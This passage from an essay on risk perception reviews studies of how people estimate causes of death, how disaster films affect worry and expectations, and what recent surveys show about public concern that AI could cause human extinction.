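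One remedy in the post is to ask for comparisons, such as whether a risk is greater or smaller than that of being struck by lightning. Karger tried something similar on his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez. He asked her for the chance that someone in the United States would die from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than 1 in a million. He then told her the chance for lightning was about 1 in 300,000. She reasoned that fatal stings were probably more common than fatal lightning strikes and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. He said the correct figure was about 1 in 50,000.

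The example helped because Rodriguez knew enough to compare stings with lightning. Few people could say with the same confidence whether extinction from AI is more or less likely than a particular newborn becoming president. Karger stressed that researchers did not yet know whether such examples improve forecasts on average. His colleague Pavel Atanasov was running a large experiment to find out. Forecasts from the first few hundred people seemed to show that some ways of asking produce more accurate answers than others. The experiment uses questions with known answers, like the one about stings, so it can show which format works best for rare events with good records. It is much harder to check whether the same format would work for an event that has never happened.

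## Judged and actual deaths from dramatic and ordinary hazards

Governments count deaths by cause, so researchers can check whether people overestimate the hazards that are easiest to picture. Most of the evidence that they do comes from a single study published in 1978, and later studies have mostly failed to find the same pattern. Textbooks have long taught that people overestimate deaths from tornadoes and murder and underestimate deaths from diabetes and asthma, and they attribute these errors to news coverage that favours violent and sudden deaths.

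### Forty-one causes of death

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, chose 41 causes of death with yearly American statistics, including botulism (about 2 deaths a year) and heart disease (738,000). In their first experiment, 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters judged which cause in each of 106 pairs was more likely to kill someone, and how many times more likely it was. The students picked the right cause 71% of the time and the League members 77%. But only 20% of the students thought strokes killed more people than all accidents combined, when strokes actually killed 85% more.

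Another 74 people estimated the yearly deaths from each cause. The researchers gave each person one true figure as a guide, either 50,000 deaths from motor vehicle accidents or 1,000 from electrocution. People who saw the larger figure gave higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes, which suggests anchoring.

In both groups, estimates varied much less from one cause of death to another than the true figures did. Heart disease killed about 360,000 times as many people as botulism, but the average estimates of the group that saw the larger figure differed by a factor of only 68. In general, people overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones.

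Lichtenstein and colleagues wanted to know which causes people misjudged even after allowing for this tendency. They drew the curve that best predicted the estimates from the true figures, and counted a cause as overestimated if its estimate lay above the curve. These are some of the results for the group that saw the larger figure:

| Cause | Actual deaths a year | Average estimate | Estimate ÷ value on the curve |
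|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 1.82 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 | 0.32 |
| Flood | 205 | 863 | 1.77 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 0.65 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 2.10 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 0.34 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 0.54 |
| All cancer | 328,000 | 47,523 | 1.70 |

The study counted homicide as overestimated because people rated it too high compared with other causes that kill about as many people. Their estimate was still less than half the true figure, so the study did not find that people think there are more murders than there are. By the same standard, people underestimated lightning deaths, even though their estimate was slightly too high.

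Lichtenstein and colleagues noticed that most of the causes of death that people overestimated were sensational, such as tornadoes, floods and homicide, while most of those they underestimated were "quiet killers" such as diabetes and stroke. The researchers thought the availability heuristic might explain this pattern. They had not measured how easily people could imagine each kind of death, so they used newspaper coverage and the number of people killed at once as rough substitutes.

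To measure newspaper coverage, the researchers read the *Eugene Register-Guard*, a local daily in Oregon, for every other month of a year starting in January 1975. It reported 9.6 times as many homicides as suicides (278 to 29), although homicide killed 23% fewer people than suicide. It also reported 36 deaths from tornadoes and none from diabetes. Nineteen of the 41 causes of death never appeared. Of the eight measures the researchers tried, the number of deaths reported in the newspaper was the best single predictor of how far an estimate lay from the curve.

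They also tested whether a warning would help. They showed 29 people some badly wrong answers from the first experiment, explained that ease of imagining and media coverage had probably caused the errors, and asked for better answers. On average, 54% of these people improved a given answer, compared with 52% of 27 people who got no explanation. People may be unable to correct for these influences even when they know about them, or something else may have caused the errors.

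### A search for replications

The 1978 study became a standard illustration of the availability heuristic. Kahneman wrote in 2011 that media coverage warps people's estimates of causes of death, and the journalist Dan Gardner called this one of the most consistent findings in research on risk. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, points out that such claims rest almost entirely on the 1978 study. Its authors also never tested statistically whether people misjudged dramatic and undramatic causes differently.

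Pachur screened 816 articles and asked researchers on a professional mailing list for unpublished data, looking for studies that used at least 20 of the original causes of death and measured both people's estimates and media coverage. He found two such studies. Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser questioned 45 people in Germany for *Judgments of Risk Frequencies* (2005), and Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann questioned 85 in Switzerland for *How Do People Judge Risks* (2012).

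He classed 22 causes as dramatic and 17 as undramatic, based on remarks in the original research, and left out two that those remarks didn't cover. This method is slightly circular, because the original researchers had called some causes sensational after seeing that people overestimated them. As an independent check, he had 250 Americans rate how dramatic each cause was from 1 to 9. Their ratings mostly agreed with his two groups (a correlation of 0.70).

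Pachur then compared rankings rather than raw numbers, because the raw figures are highly skewed. He gave each cause a relative rank:

relative rank = (r − 1) ÷ (N − 1)

A cause's relative rank is (r − 1) ÷ (N − 1), where N is the number of causes and r is the cause's position, counting up from the least frequent. Homicide was 29th of the 41 causes in the original American statistics, so its relative rank was 28 ÷ 40, or 0.70. It was 39th by deaths reported in the Eugene newspaper (0.95) and 34th in people's estimates (about 0.83). Its relative rank was therefore 0.25 too high in the newspaper's reports and about 0.13 too high in people's estimates.

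Finally, he tested whether dramatic causes were more likely to be too high in each ranking, after accounting for how common they really were. He reported the results as Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 8 means the data are 8 times as probable if drama makes a difference as they are if it makes none, and a factor below 1 means they are more probable if it makes none.

| Dataset | Media coverage: two groups | Media coverage: drama ratings | People's estimates: two groups | People's estimates: drama ratings |
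|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1978 | 747 | 28,120 | 8.2 | 6.2 |
| Germany, 2005 | 1.9 | 62 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Switzerland, 2012 | 15,941 | 19,907 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| All three | 2,430 | 210,914 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

Media coverage was skewed toward dramatic causes in all three countries, though the German evidence was weak when Pachur used his two groups instead of the ratings. People's estimates were skewed toward dramatic causes only in the original study. Across the three datasets together, the estimates were five to seven times more probable if drama made no difference than if it did.

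Being dramatic moved a cause up the media ranking by 0.26, or about ten places in a list of 41. It moved a cause up people's ranking by 0.03, or about one place, with a margin of error from about one place down to nearly four places up.

Pachur also found eight datasets with estimates but no measure of media coverage, and adding them made the overall result less clear. The Bayes factors for all eleven datasets were 0.40 and 0.67, which lean towards no difference but are too close to 1 to be conclusive. When he used the drama ratings, he found a small effect in the direction the textbooks describe, and its margin of error excluded zero. People may therefore overrate dramatic hazards slightly, but much less than media coverage overrepresents them.

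### What rankings leave out

People can rank causes of death correctly while badly misjudging how many deaths each one causes. If they thought heart disease killed a tenth as many people as it does but still placed it above every other single disease, Pachur's method would record no error. He acknowledges this, but notes that the method did detect a difference in the 1978 data. He also used group averages, which can hide how individuals judge, though the German and Swiss researchers had reached similar conclusions from individual answers. Nobody has defined "dramatic" precisely. His raters scored cancers as highly dramatic, perhaps because they associate cancer with painful deaths.

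People seem to know the order of hazards better than the numbers. In *Judged Lethality*, Fischhoff and MacGregor (1983) asked people in four mathematically equivalent ways how deadly various causes of death were. Their answers put the causes in much the same order each time, and that order was fairly close to the official one, but their absolute estimates varied enormously. Much the same happened when the public estimated the risk of extinction first as a percentage and then as "1 in X". Pachur's result is therefore encouraging about how people compare hazards, but it does not show that they know how many people each hazard kills.

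### Deaths among people they know

Pachur thinks people don't copy the media's lopsided coverage because they rely mainly on deaths among their family, friends and acquaintances. In the three main datasets, participants gave higher estimates for causes that had killed more people in their social circles, even after accounting for how common the causes were. The Bayes factor for this link was about 120. For a link between estimates and media coverage it was 0.17, which favours no link.

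Relying on social circles would be sensible, because in all three datasets deaths among acquaintances matched the official ranking more closely than media coverage did. An uncle's death counts once whether he dies of a stroke or in a plane crash, while editors choose which deaths to report.

Hertwig and colleagues compared this explanation with others. In one of their studies, 40 students judged which disease was more common in each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 cancers, and another 40 did the same for 24 infections. Where a student knew more people with one disease than the other, that difference predicted 78% of the choices about cancers and 63% of those about infections, compared with 50% for guessing. How quickly the student recognised each disease's name, a measure of how easily it came to mind, predicted 70% and 57%. The cases students could recall thus seemed to matter more than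 ease. But students knew more people with one disease than the other in only 24% of the pairs, because most knew nobody with most of the diseases.

Another explanation did about as well across their studies. People may keep a rough tally, from every source, of how often each hazard occurs, and make random errors when they report it. This would also help explain why people seem to overestimate rare causes and underestimate common ones. When two sets of numbers match imperfectly, items at the extremes of one tend to be nearer the middle of the other, so the rarest causes tend to get less extreme estimates. To check this, Hertwig and colleagues predicted the true figures from the estimates. The pattern reversed, and people now appeared to underestimate rare causes. The reversal was not perfectly symmetrical, so random error may not explain everything. But if random error can produce much of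 the similarity between estimates for botulism and heart disease, that similarity is poor evidence for the strong claim.

The Swiss study measured media influence more directly. Pachur and colleagues asked students how many deaths from each cause they could recall among people they knew, how many they could recall from news, films and novels, and how much they dreaded each cause. The students also chose which of two causes killed more people. For pairs where every measure gave a prediction, recalled deaths among acquaintances predicted 82% of choices and dread predicted 77%. Adding deaths recalled from news and fiction to those among acquaintances made the predictions worse.

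Neither study changed what people recalled, so beliefs about how common a cause of death is could partly have shaped their recall. Someone who believes heart disease is common may be quicker to assume that a great-uncle died of it. Most of the Swiss participants were young women, who may have known few people with the diseases of old age.

### Hazards with no victims to recall

Knowing victims seems to protect people's estimates of ordinary hazards from lopsided coverage. Nobody knows a victim of an AI catastrophe, so people lack this protection when they judge how likely one is. Some people do know victims of harms that AI already causes, such as fraud with cloned voices, so the protection may still apply to those harms.

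People do not necessarily rely on media coverage when they have too few personal cases to go on. In the Swiss study, deaths among acquaintances often gave students no reason to choose one cause over another. For those choices, adding cases from news and fiction predicted 50% of the answers, no better than guessing. For example, students recalled an average of 126 flood deaths from the media and no measles deaths, and knew almost nobody who had died of either. Their median estimate was 15 deaths a year for each.

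These students were judging deaths in Switzerland, though, and could presumably disregard foreign floods they had seen on the news. They also knew something about Swiss weather and medicine. People have much less information when they judge whether an AI system could cause a catastrophe.

Dread correctly predicted 65% of the choices that personal cases could not, though possibly only because people dread common hazards more. In a separate study of 24 cancers, however, Pachur and colleagues found that dread did not indicate how many people each cancer killed, yet it still predicted 61% of the choices that personal cases left open. Dread may therefore raise estimates for an AI catastrophe more than the amount of coverage does, although people may also dread what they already think likely.

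The wording of the question also matters. When the Swiss students judged which cause carried a higher risk of dying, rather than which killed more people, dread predicted their answers about as well as personal cases did. Pachur accepts that media coverage may affect how concerned people are about a hazard even if it does not distort their estimates of deaths. Survey answers about how worried people are about AI may therefore reflect influences that answers about probability would not.

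Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that the biases they had found might be even stronger for hazards without good statistics, such as genetic engineering and nuclear waste, but they had no data on such hazards. They had also excluded causes of death that were obscure or varied greatly from year to year, so their list contained nothing much like an unprecedented catastrophe.

Knowing no one who has died of an ordinary hazard is some evidence that it is rare. If a disease killed one person in a hundred every year, most people would soon know someone who had died of it. But if a catastrophe can happen only once, no one will know a victim beforehand, whether it is likely or not.

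## Films, fiction and expectations of the future

Almost everyone has seen an AI catastrophe in a film. Audience research suggests that films do more to change what people can picture, and how much they worry, than what they expect to happen.

Much of this research measures attitudes, such as whether people oppose a technology, rather than how probable they think an outcome is, so it cannot test either the weak claim or the strong one.

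### Nuclear war on television

On 20 November 1983, during a tense period of the Cold War, the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the United States. *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) puts the audience at about 100 million people. About 46% of American homes with a television had it on. Ten years earlier, Tversky and Kahneman had remarked that an accidental nuclear war seems more likely after a vivid film about one, and *The Day After* was much the kind of film they had in mind.

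Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. They examined, among other things, whether the film made nuclear war more prominent in people's minds and whether it affected their belief that their own political actions could help prevent one. Neither measures how likely people thought a war was. Someone who thinks about nuclear war every day may still trust the superpowers to avoid it, and someone who comes to believe that protest works may think war less likely. Two rounds of questions also can't show how long a change lasts.

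People choose what to watch, so viewers and non-viewers may have had different opinions about nuclear war before the film began. That is less of a problem when nearly half the country's homes tune in, but with an audience that large, people who missed the film would still have seen the news coverage and heard their friends discuss it. This makes them a poor comparison group.

### An ice age in the cinema

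Researchers learned more from *The Day After Tomorrow*, a 2004 disaster film about climate change, because they asked its viewers about likelihood as well as worry. In the film, global warming shuts down an Atlantic current that helps keep the north warm. A huge wave floods Manhattan, storms freeze people almost instantly, and a new ice age begins. In *Double Impact*, Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Pohlenz (2004) judged that global warming might shut down the current but was very unlikely to cause an ice age. They called the film's sudden temperature drops of 150°F (83°C) false.

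Lowe, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *Does tomorrow ever come?*, surveyed people at a cinema in Norwich, England, just before and just after they saw the film. Among the 301 people who completed both questionnaires, average concern about climate change rose slightly, from 4.20 to 4.39 on a five-point scale. About 26% became more concerned, 12% became less concerned, and the rest gave the same answer.

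They also rated how likely they were to experience climate change in their own lifetimes, on a scale from 1 (absolutely impossible) to 8 (absolutely certain). This rating fell from 5.55 to 5.32. The film had made people slightly more worried about climate change and slightly less inclined to expect it, and neither change was likely to be due to chance.

After the film, viewers were also more concerned about radioactive waste and biodiversity loss, although the film is about neither. Finding a climate disaster easier to picture doesn't explain why they would worry more about radioactive waste. Perhaps the film left them uneasy about the environment in general.

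The same viewers rated the likelihood of sudden climate change like that in the film. Their average was 4.34, almost a full point below their rating for experiencing climate change in their lifetimes. This is hard to reconcile with the strong claim, since they had just watched a sudden freeze, which must have been at least as easy to picture. The weak claim could still be true. Their average was close to the middle of the scale, which is high for something that scientists thought close to impossible. The film may have raised it, but nobody asked the question before the film, so there is no way to tell. Some people may also have chosen the middle because they had no idea.

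Reusswig and his colleagues questioned a larger audience in six German cities, again before and after the film. They expected viewers to come out thinking climate change more probable. The answers of the 1,103 people who answered this question both times went the other way:

| Probability of global climate change | Before the film | After the film |
|---|---|---|
| Very probable | 41.8% | 25.7% |
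| Rather probable | 49.2% | 62.9% |
| Rather improbable | 7.9% | 10.6% |
| Very improbable | 1.1% | 0.8% |

In all, 310 people lowered their answer and 119 raised it. Most of those who lowered it went from "very probable" to "rather probable", so they had become less certain but still believed in climate change.

Only about 10% of viewers called the film pure fiction, while about 80% thought it exaggerated something scientifically sound, so most don't seem to have become less sure of climate change because they thought the film was nonsense. Reusswig and colleagues suggest another explanation, which they call highly speculative. Viewers had expected slow warming, mostly in distant countries, and then saw New York freeze within days. If the researchers are right, viewers answering the second time vividly pictured climate change as a sudden freeze, and found that less believable than the gradual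 warming they had expected before.

American results suggest the opposite. Leiserowitz ran national surveys a week before the release of the film *The Day After Tomorrow* and three weeks after, and describes them in an essay of the same name. In the later survey, 83% of people who had seen the film were concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of those who had not. More than 80% of viewers thought global warming was likely to cause more intense weather over the next 50 years, compared with 72% of non-viewers. Viewers were also more likely to believe that global warming could shut down the Gulf Stream or bring on an ice age.

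Of all the film studies' results, these best support the weak claim, because they include people's judgments of how likely the events in the film were. The differences are modest, however, and the film may not have caused them. People who already worried about the climate were probably more willing to pay to see a film about it. Leiserowitz controlled for demographics and politics, but two people of the same age and party can still differ in how worried they were beforehand. A columnist on Big Think argues that many films about public issues attract people who are already sympathetic. For example, religious Americans went to see *The Passion of the Christ* and came away with their faith strengthened, while very few non-religious people went.

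The British and German studies avoid this problem because they compared each viewer's answers with the same viewer's earlier answers. Their results may still not apply to people who would never have bought a ticket. In Germany, 36% of the audience gave an interest in the climate as one of their reasons for coming, though in Norwich only 5% gave an interest in climate or environmental films as a reason. Neither study had a control group. Reusswig and colleagues decided against one because they were short of time and money. People who fill in nearly the same questionnaire twice in one evening may guess what the researchers are looking for and report more concern. But that would not explain why respondents thought climate change less likely the second time.

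The surveys also asked different questions. Stronger storms fit what most people already believed about global warming, so a film full of storms could easily make stronger storms seem more likely. An ice age doesn't fit those beliefs, and it may have made Germans doubt global warming altogether. Germans also had less room to become more convinced, because 91% already thought climate change very or rather probable.

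### How long the effects lasted

Eleven of the Norwich viewers joined discussion groups a month later. Some said the film had made them think, but that the feeling had faded as they got on with their lives. Most did not believe its events could happen. One said they would have taken the same story more seriously from the BBC. Another compared it to *28 Days Later*, a horror film that had left them wondering for about a month how they would protect their family if the rest of the country turned into zombies. This suggests that people can imagine an event for weeks without expecting it to happen.

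The German researchers telephoned some of their viewers about four weeks after the film. Of the 99 who answered the probability question all three times, 48 called climate change very probable before the film, 30 just after it and 33 on the telephone. The number who called it rather or very improbable was 7 before the film, 7 just after it and 12 on the telephone. The doubts may therefore have lasted longer than the excitement, but the numbers are small, and viewers who gave their telephone numbers were probably unusually interested in the subject.

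Leiserowitz ran a third survey after four months to look for lasting effects, but his essay gives no results from it. He and Philip Solomon Hart also counted visits to websites about global warming. Visits were higher than usual from 10 days before the film's release until 19 days after it. Because the increase began before the release, advertising and news coverage must have caused part of it.

The original report of the American study, *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), distinguishes concern from worry. Both viewers and non-viewers expressed a lot of concern about global warming, but fewer actively worried about it. Surveys that ask whether people are "concerned" may therefore overstate how prominent a danger is in their lives.

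### Killer robots

Opponents of autonomous weapons, which can attack targets without a human decision, often call them "killer robots". Supporters of the weapons accuse these opponents of exploiting fears that people picked up from films. The American political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this claim in an experiment they published in 2018 and summarized on the website Good Authority.

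Researchers asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons and varied whether the question called them "killer robots". They also asked which of a list of hit films and series people had seen, including several with killer robots. Half the sample answered the film questions first, so they had just thought about science fiction when they gave their opinions on weapons.

Neither the name nor the reminder made a significant difference overall. In an earlier survey by Carpenter, support for a ban also stayed the same whether people read about the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" or a campaign to ban "fully autonomous weapons".

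People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons. Answering the film questions first strengthened this opposition, but only among the most devoted fans. Young and Carpenter concluded that most Americans oppose the weapons for what they are rather than because of films. When people explained their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or tactical reasons.

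Young and Carpenter did not choose who watched science fiction, so the films may not be why fans are more opposed. People who already distrust military technology may enjoy films in which it goes wrong. The stronger reaction among fans who answered the film questions first is better evidence, because the researchers set the order of the questions. But fans were a small part of the sample, and differences within small groups are often due to chance.

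The lack of an overall effect doesn't show that films have no influence. Most Americans already know about the Terminator, so a list of film titles probably did little to make killer robots easier to imagine. An experiment like this can't measure the effect of seeing such films over a lifetime, because it only tests the effect of a reminder.

It also measured opposition, not expectations. Someone may oppose autonomous weapons because they think a machine should never decide to kill, even one that works perfectly, and might still think a machine uprising is impossible.

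Other surveys have linked watching science fiction to attitudes towards AI, but they have the same two weaknesses: people choose what they watch, and the surveys measure attitudes rather than how likely people think an outcome is. *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (Bode et al., 2024) pointed out that researchers have paid more attention to the stories people tell about intelligent machines than to how audiences respond to them. A better test would randomly assign people to watch either a film about an AI takeover or an unrelated film, then ask them weeks later how likely they think a takeover is.

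### What students could imagine and what they expected

In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) came closer to separating imagination from expectation. Instead of running an experiment, they interviewed 60 university students in Budapest, aged 19 to 23. They interviewed half between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and the other half between October 2024 and February 2025. None of the students studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and none worked in IT. Only 15 said they liked science fiction.

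The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very negative and a very positive future involving AI and robots, without considering how likely either was. They asked separately what the student expected to happen.

Students found it easy to describe negative futures, usually with the help of films. Many thought of *The Terminator* first, and others mentioned *The Matrix* or the television series *Black Mirror*. They described machine dictatorships, wars between people and robots, and lives without purpose. About a third gave a title instead of a description (one answered, "Like the Matrix!") and assumed the interviewer would know what they meant.

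Students found positive futures much harder to describe. They hoped for better healthcare or safer countries but gave few details, and their examples were often close to the present, such as robots that wash the dishes or houses that respond to voice commands. They rarely mentioned a hopeful film. More than half said a negative future was easier to talk about, though some said a positive one was.

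Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "AI futures imagination gap". They attribute it to a shortage of hopeful stories to borrow from. One student said such stories are scarce because a world in which everyone is happy has less potential for drama. Vicsek and Pinter worry that people who can't describe a good future with AI will find it hard to argue for one. They recommend exercises in which people agree on a future they want and then work backwards to the steps that would lead to it.

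Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction before anyone asked about it. Only eight said it had not influenced them, and seven of those eight had mentioned it unprompted. Some had never seen the films they referred to and had picked up the idea of a machine takeover from friends or internet jokes.

Yet students generally thought futures like those in the films were improbable, or possible only in 100 to 200 years. Only two called science fiction highly realistic, and six called it entirely unrealistic. Most of the others thought it contained some truth but greatly exaggerated it. They expected milder versions of the problems in the films and found it easier to believe in a moderately good future where robots help with everyday tasks.

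This counts against the strong claim that people judge probability only by ease of imagining. If they did, the students who found a dystopia easier to describe should also have thought it more likely than a pleasant future. Vicsek and Pinter don't report how each student answered both questions. But more than half found the negative future easier to describe, and only one or two thought that events like those in the films might really happen, so most of those who found it easier must have doubted that it would come true.

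The comparison is imperfect because the two kinds of future differed in more than how easy they were to imagine. A machine dictatorship would be a far bigger change than a robot that does the cooking, so the students may have thought it less likely. But that explanation would also contradict the strong claim, which is that only ease of imagining affects people's judgments.

A few students said the positive future was easier to imagine, and one said this was partly because he thought it more likely. Vicsek and Pinter suspect some wishful thinking in such answers. His explanation may also be accurate, in which case thinking the future likely made it easier for him to imagine. Researchers who found a correlation between ease of imagining and judged probability would have to rule out this reverse effect before treating the correlation as support for the weak claim.

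The interviews don't contradict the weak claim, because science fiction may have led the students to expect moderate versions of dangers they would otherwise have ignored. To test this, Vicsek and Pinter would have needed to compare them with similar students who knew nothing about killer robots or machine takeovers, and Budapest probably has very few such students.

Films can also reduce concern. A few students found films about AI so negative that they became more optimistic about it, which Vicsek and Pinter call a "boomerang effect". The German filmgoers who became less sure about climate change may have reacted similarly. Vicsek and Pinter add that people may dismiss a real danger from AI because it sounds like the plot of a film.

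Students who knew a film was unrealistic still found it useful for explaining what they meant. Jenny Kitzinger, a British researcher whom Vicsek and Pinter cite, had similarly found that people discussing new biotechnologies referred to films without treating them as forecasts. Experts also refer to films. Drezner notes that Ian Hogarth, co-author of an annual report on the state of AI, mentioned *Jurassic Park* in an essay warning about the race to build more powerful systems. A reference to a film therefore does not show that the speaker's beliefs came from it.

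### Before and after ChatGPT

Students in the first round of interviews had little experience of AI beyond assistants such as Siri, which several did not consider real AI. They relied heavily on science fiction. By the second round, many had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney, and they talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair automated decisions. Some thought ChatGPT's fluency made the films more believable, while others thought using it showed how much the films exaggerated.

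Students' views on art changed the most. In the first round, students often assumed that AI would not produce real art for the foreseeable future, if ever. By the second, this assumption had largely disappeared, and some worried that AI was already moving into artistic work. The earlier students could easily picture a war against robots but did not expect one, and they did not foresee AI's move into art, which was only a year or two away. Tversky and Kahneman's account of imagination would predict this, since they thought people underrate outcomes for which they have no ready scenario. However, the two rounds involved different students, so they cannot show whether any individual changed their mind.

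Sixty students from one city cannot show what people in general expect. Vicsek and Pinter point to earlier research in which younger and better-educated people were less afraid of AI, and engineers or older people might have answered differently. The students may also have played down the influence of films to avoid seeming gullible to an interviewer. AI has also become much more capable since the second round ended in February 2025.

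The students' forecasts are also hard to turn into probabilities. "Unlikely" could mean 1 in 10 or 1 in a million. A student who puts a machine dictatorship 150 years away may think it has almost no chance of happening this century but is quite likely eventually. Another student might say "in 200 years" as a polite way to say "never". Both would sound equally unworried in an interview, although they disagree about whether it will happen.

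## Surveys and experiments on public concern about AI

In September 2026, 73% of Americans told one pollster they were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Two weeks later, 33% told another that the growth of AI carried a high risk of human extinction. Both figures can be right, because people can worry about a danger without thinking it likely. People also differ in whether they think of the danger without being prompted, and in what they want governments to do about it. Commentators often treat survey answers about one of these things as answers about another, but only the answers about likelihood are relevant to the weak and strong claims.

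### What comes to mind

Open-ended questions come closest to measuring how easily a risk comes to mind, which is what the availability heuristic is about. Since December 2022 the Existential Risk Observatory, a group interested in public awareness of AI risk, has asked Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years, from most to least probable. It counts respondents as naming AI if they write AI, robots or computers, but not if they write only "technology".

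The share naming AI was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey. With about 300 people in each survey, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points for the first figure and 5 for the last. Chance can't plausibly explain the rise from 7% to 24%, but it could explain the rise from 12% to 15%.

When asked about extinction, 93% of the first sample left AI off their lists, even though *The Terminator* had been famous for decades. Being able to picture a machine uprising was evidently not enough to bring it to mind. Films about killer robots were already familiar by 2022, so the rise since then is probably due more to AI products and news about them.

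The Existential Risk Observatory calls its method rough because some people contradict themselves or don't take the questions seriously. One reader objected that a person may know about the danger from AI but think three other dangers are more likely. The objection is fair because the question asks for the most likely causes, and people can list only the ones they think of. The group also tried asking for probabilities, but many people gave a probability for extinction, sometimes a high one, without seeing any extinction risk from AI.

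Rethink Priorities, a research organization, asked 1,452 British adults a similar question in the summer of 2024 and weighted the answers to match the population. Its report compares the results with a 2023 YouGov poll in which Britons picked up to three causes from a list.

| Cause of extinction | Named without a list, 2024 | Picked from a list, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
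| Nuclear war or weapons | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% |
| AI | 9% | 17% |

People named most causes less often when choosing from a list than when answering freely, partly because they picked about two items from the list but wrote down three of their own. They named AI nearly twice as often when choosing from the list. Nuclear war also did better on the list, but many people who answered freely wrote only "war", which the researchers counted separately. Rethink Priorities suggests that AI may not occur to people until they see it on a list, when it strikes them as plausible. Or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly.

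Both organizations recruited through Prolific, a website where people sign up to take paid surveys. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser 2026) excludes all such opt-in polls from its comparison of American surveys on AI. It cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When the Pew Research Center put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed. Surveys that recruit from one website measure trends more reliably than levels, so the rise the Observatory found is better evidence than its 24% figure.

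### How worried people are

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. It asked how concerned they were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Of those who answered, 73% were concerned (38% very and 35% somewhat), 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all.

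"Could potentially" covers even small chances. Someone who puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 can sensibly be very concerned, since everyone's life is at stake. Roser restates the result as most Americans believing there is a risk that AI could threaten humanity's survival. That is reasonable if "risk" means any chance worth worrying about, but the result doesn't show that 73% think extinction is likely.

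The Quinnipiac University Poll also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, which 52% chose, or about autonomous AI agents, which 33% chose. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a poll from the same month. These results suggest that worry about AI doesn't come mainly from films about robot uprisings. They don't rule out an effect of imaginability, because people can also easily picture a criminal or a hostile government using AI.

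Broader questions reveal even less about fear of catastrophe, because someone can like AI in general and still fear a disaster. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, while 9% were more excited than concerned. Gallup polled 37 other countries, and in 34 of them more adults had positive than negative feelings about AI, according to Chalfant's *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (2026). People in most of those countries have presumably seen the same Hollywood films as Americans, so the films alone are unlikely to explain why Americans feel worse about AI.

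### How likely people think a catastrophe is

ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos asked 2,545 adults in October 2026 to rate several possible consequences of AI. Some questions went to only half the sample. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* gives the share who saw a "high risk" of each:

| Consequence | Share seeing a high risk |
|---|---|
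| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
| Loss of many jobs | 65% |
| People losing the ability to make decisions without AI | 62% |
| Greater economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

Extinction ranked last, but a third of the country is still a large share for an event with no precedent. Some of these people may have meant that extinction would be terrible rather than that it was probable, since people use "high risk" for both.

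Other wordings produced lower figures. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters, 27% of whom said AI was likely to cause human extinction. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) describes a poll for Politico of 2,064 American adults, in which 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, another 20% saw a significant risk and 26% saw a moderate one. The share who think AI threatens humanity could therefore be reported as 17%, 37% or 63%, depending on which answers are counted.

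In an earlier survey, Rethink Priorities asked Americans for a numerical probability of extinction from AI by 2100, which none of these polls did. The median answer was about 15%, although the most common was about 1%. The median in the Forecasting Research Institute's public sample was 2% before the change of format that drastically reduced its estimates.

The order of the ABC list does not clearly count against the strong claim, because nobody asked how easily people could picture each item. Twice as many people saw a high risk of job losses as of extinction. Most people can picture killer robots, but job losses may be even easier to picture, possibly because of news coverage. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) used a language model to classify the AI risks in news stories from around the world, and existential risk made up about 3.5% of them. Editors' choice of stories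 could therefore produce the same ranking as a sober judgment of the odds.

The partisan gap is harder to explain by imaginability. Forty percent of Democrats saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 24% of Republicans, though both groups have presumably seen much the same films. But they listen to different politicians, and President Trump has called warnings about AI a hoax.

Many people may have no settled view on AI. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center told 80,000 Hours that AI is not at the front of most people's minds, so Pew often offers "not sure" as an answer. On some questions, around 20% choose it. Without that option, those people have to pick another answer, and they may pick whatever sounds moderate.

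### What people want done

In the September Quinnipiac University poll, 86% of respondents wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, more than the 73% who were concerned about human survival. Some people must therefore want standards for other reasons, such as worries about fraud or jobs.

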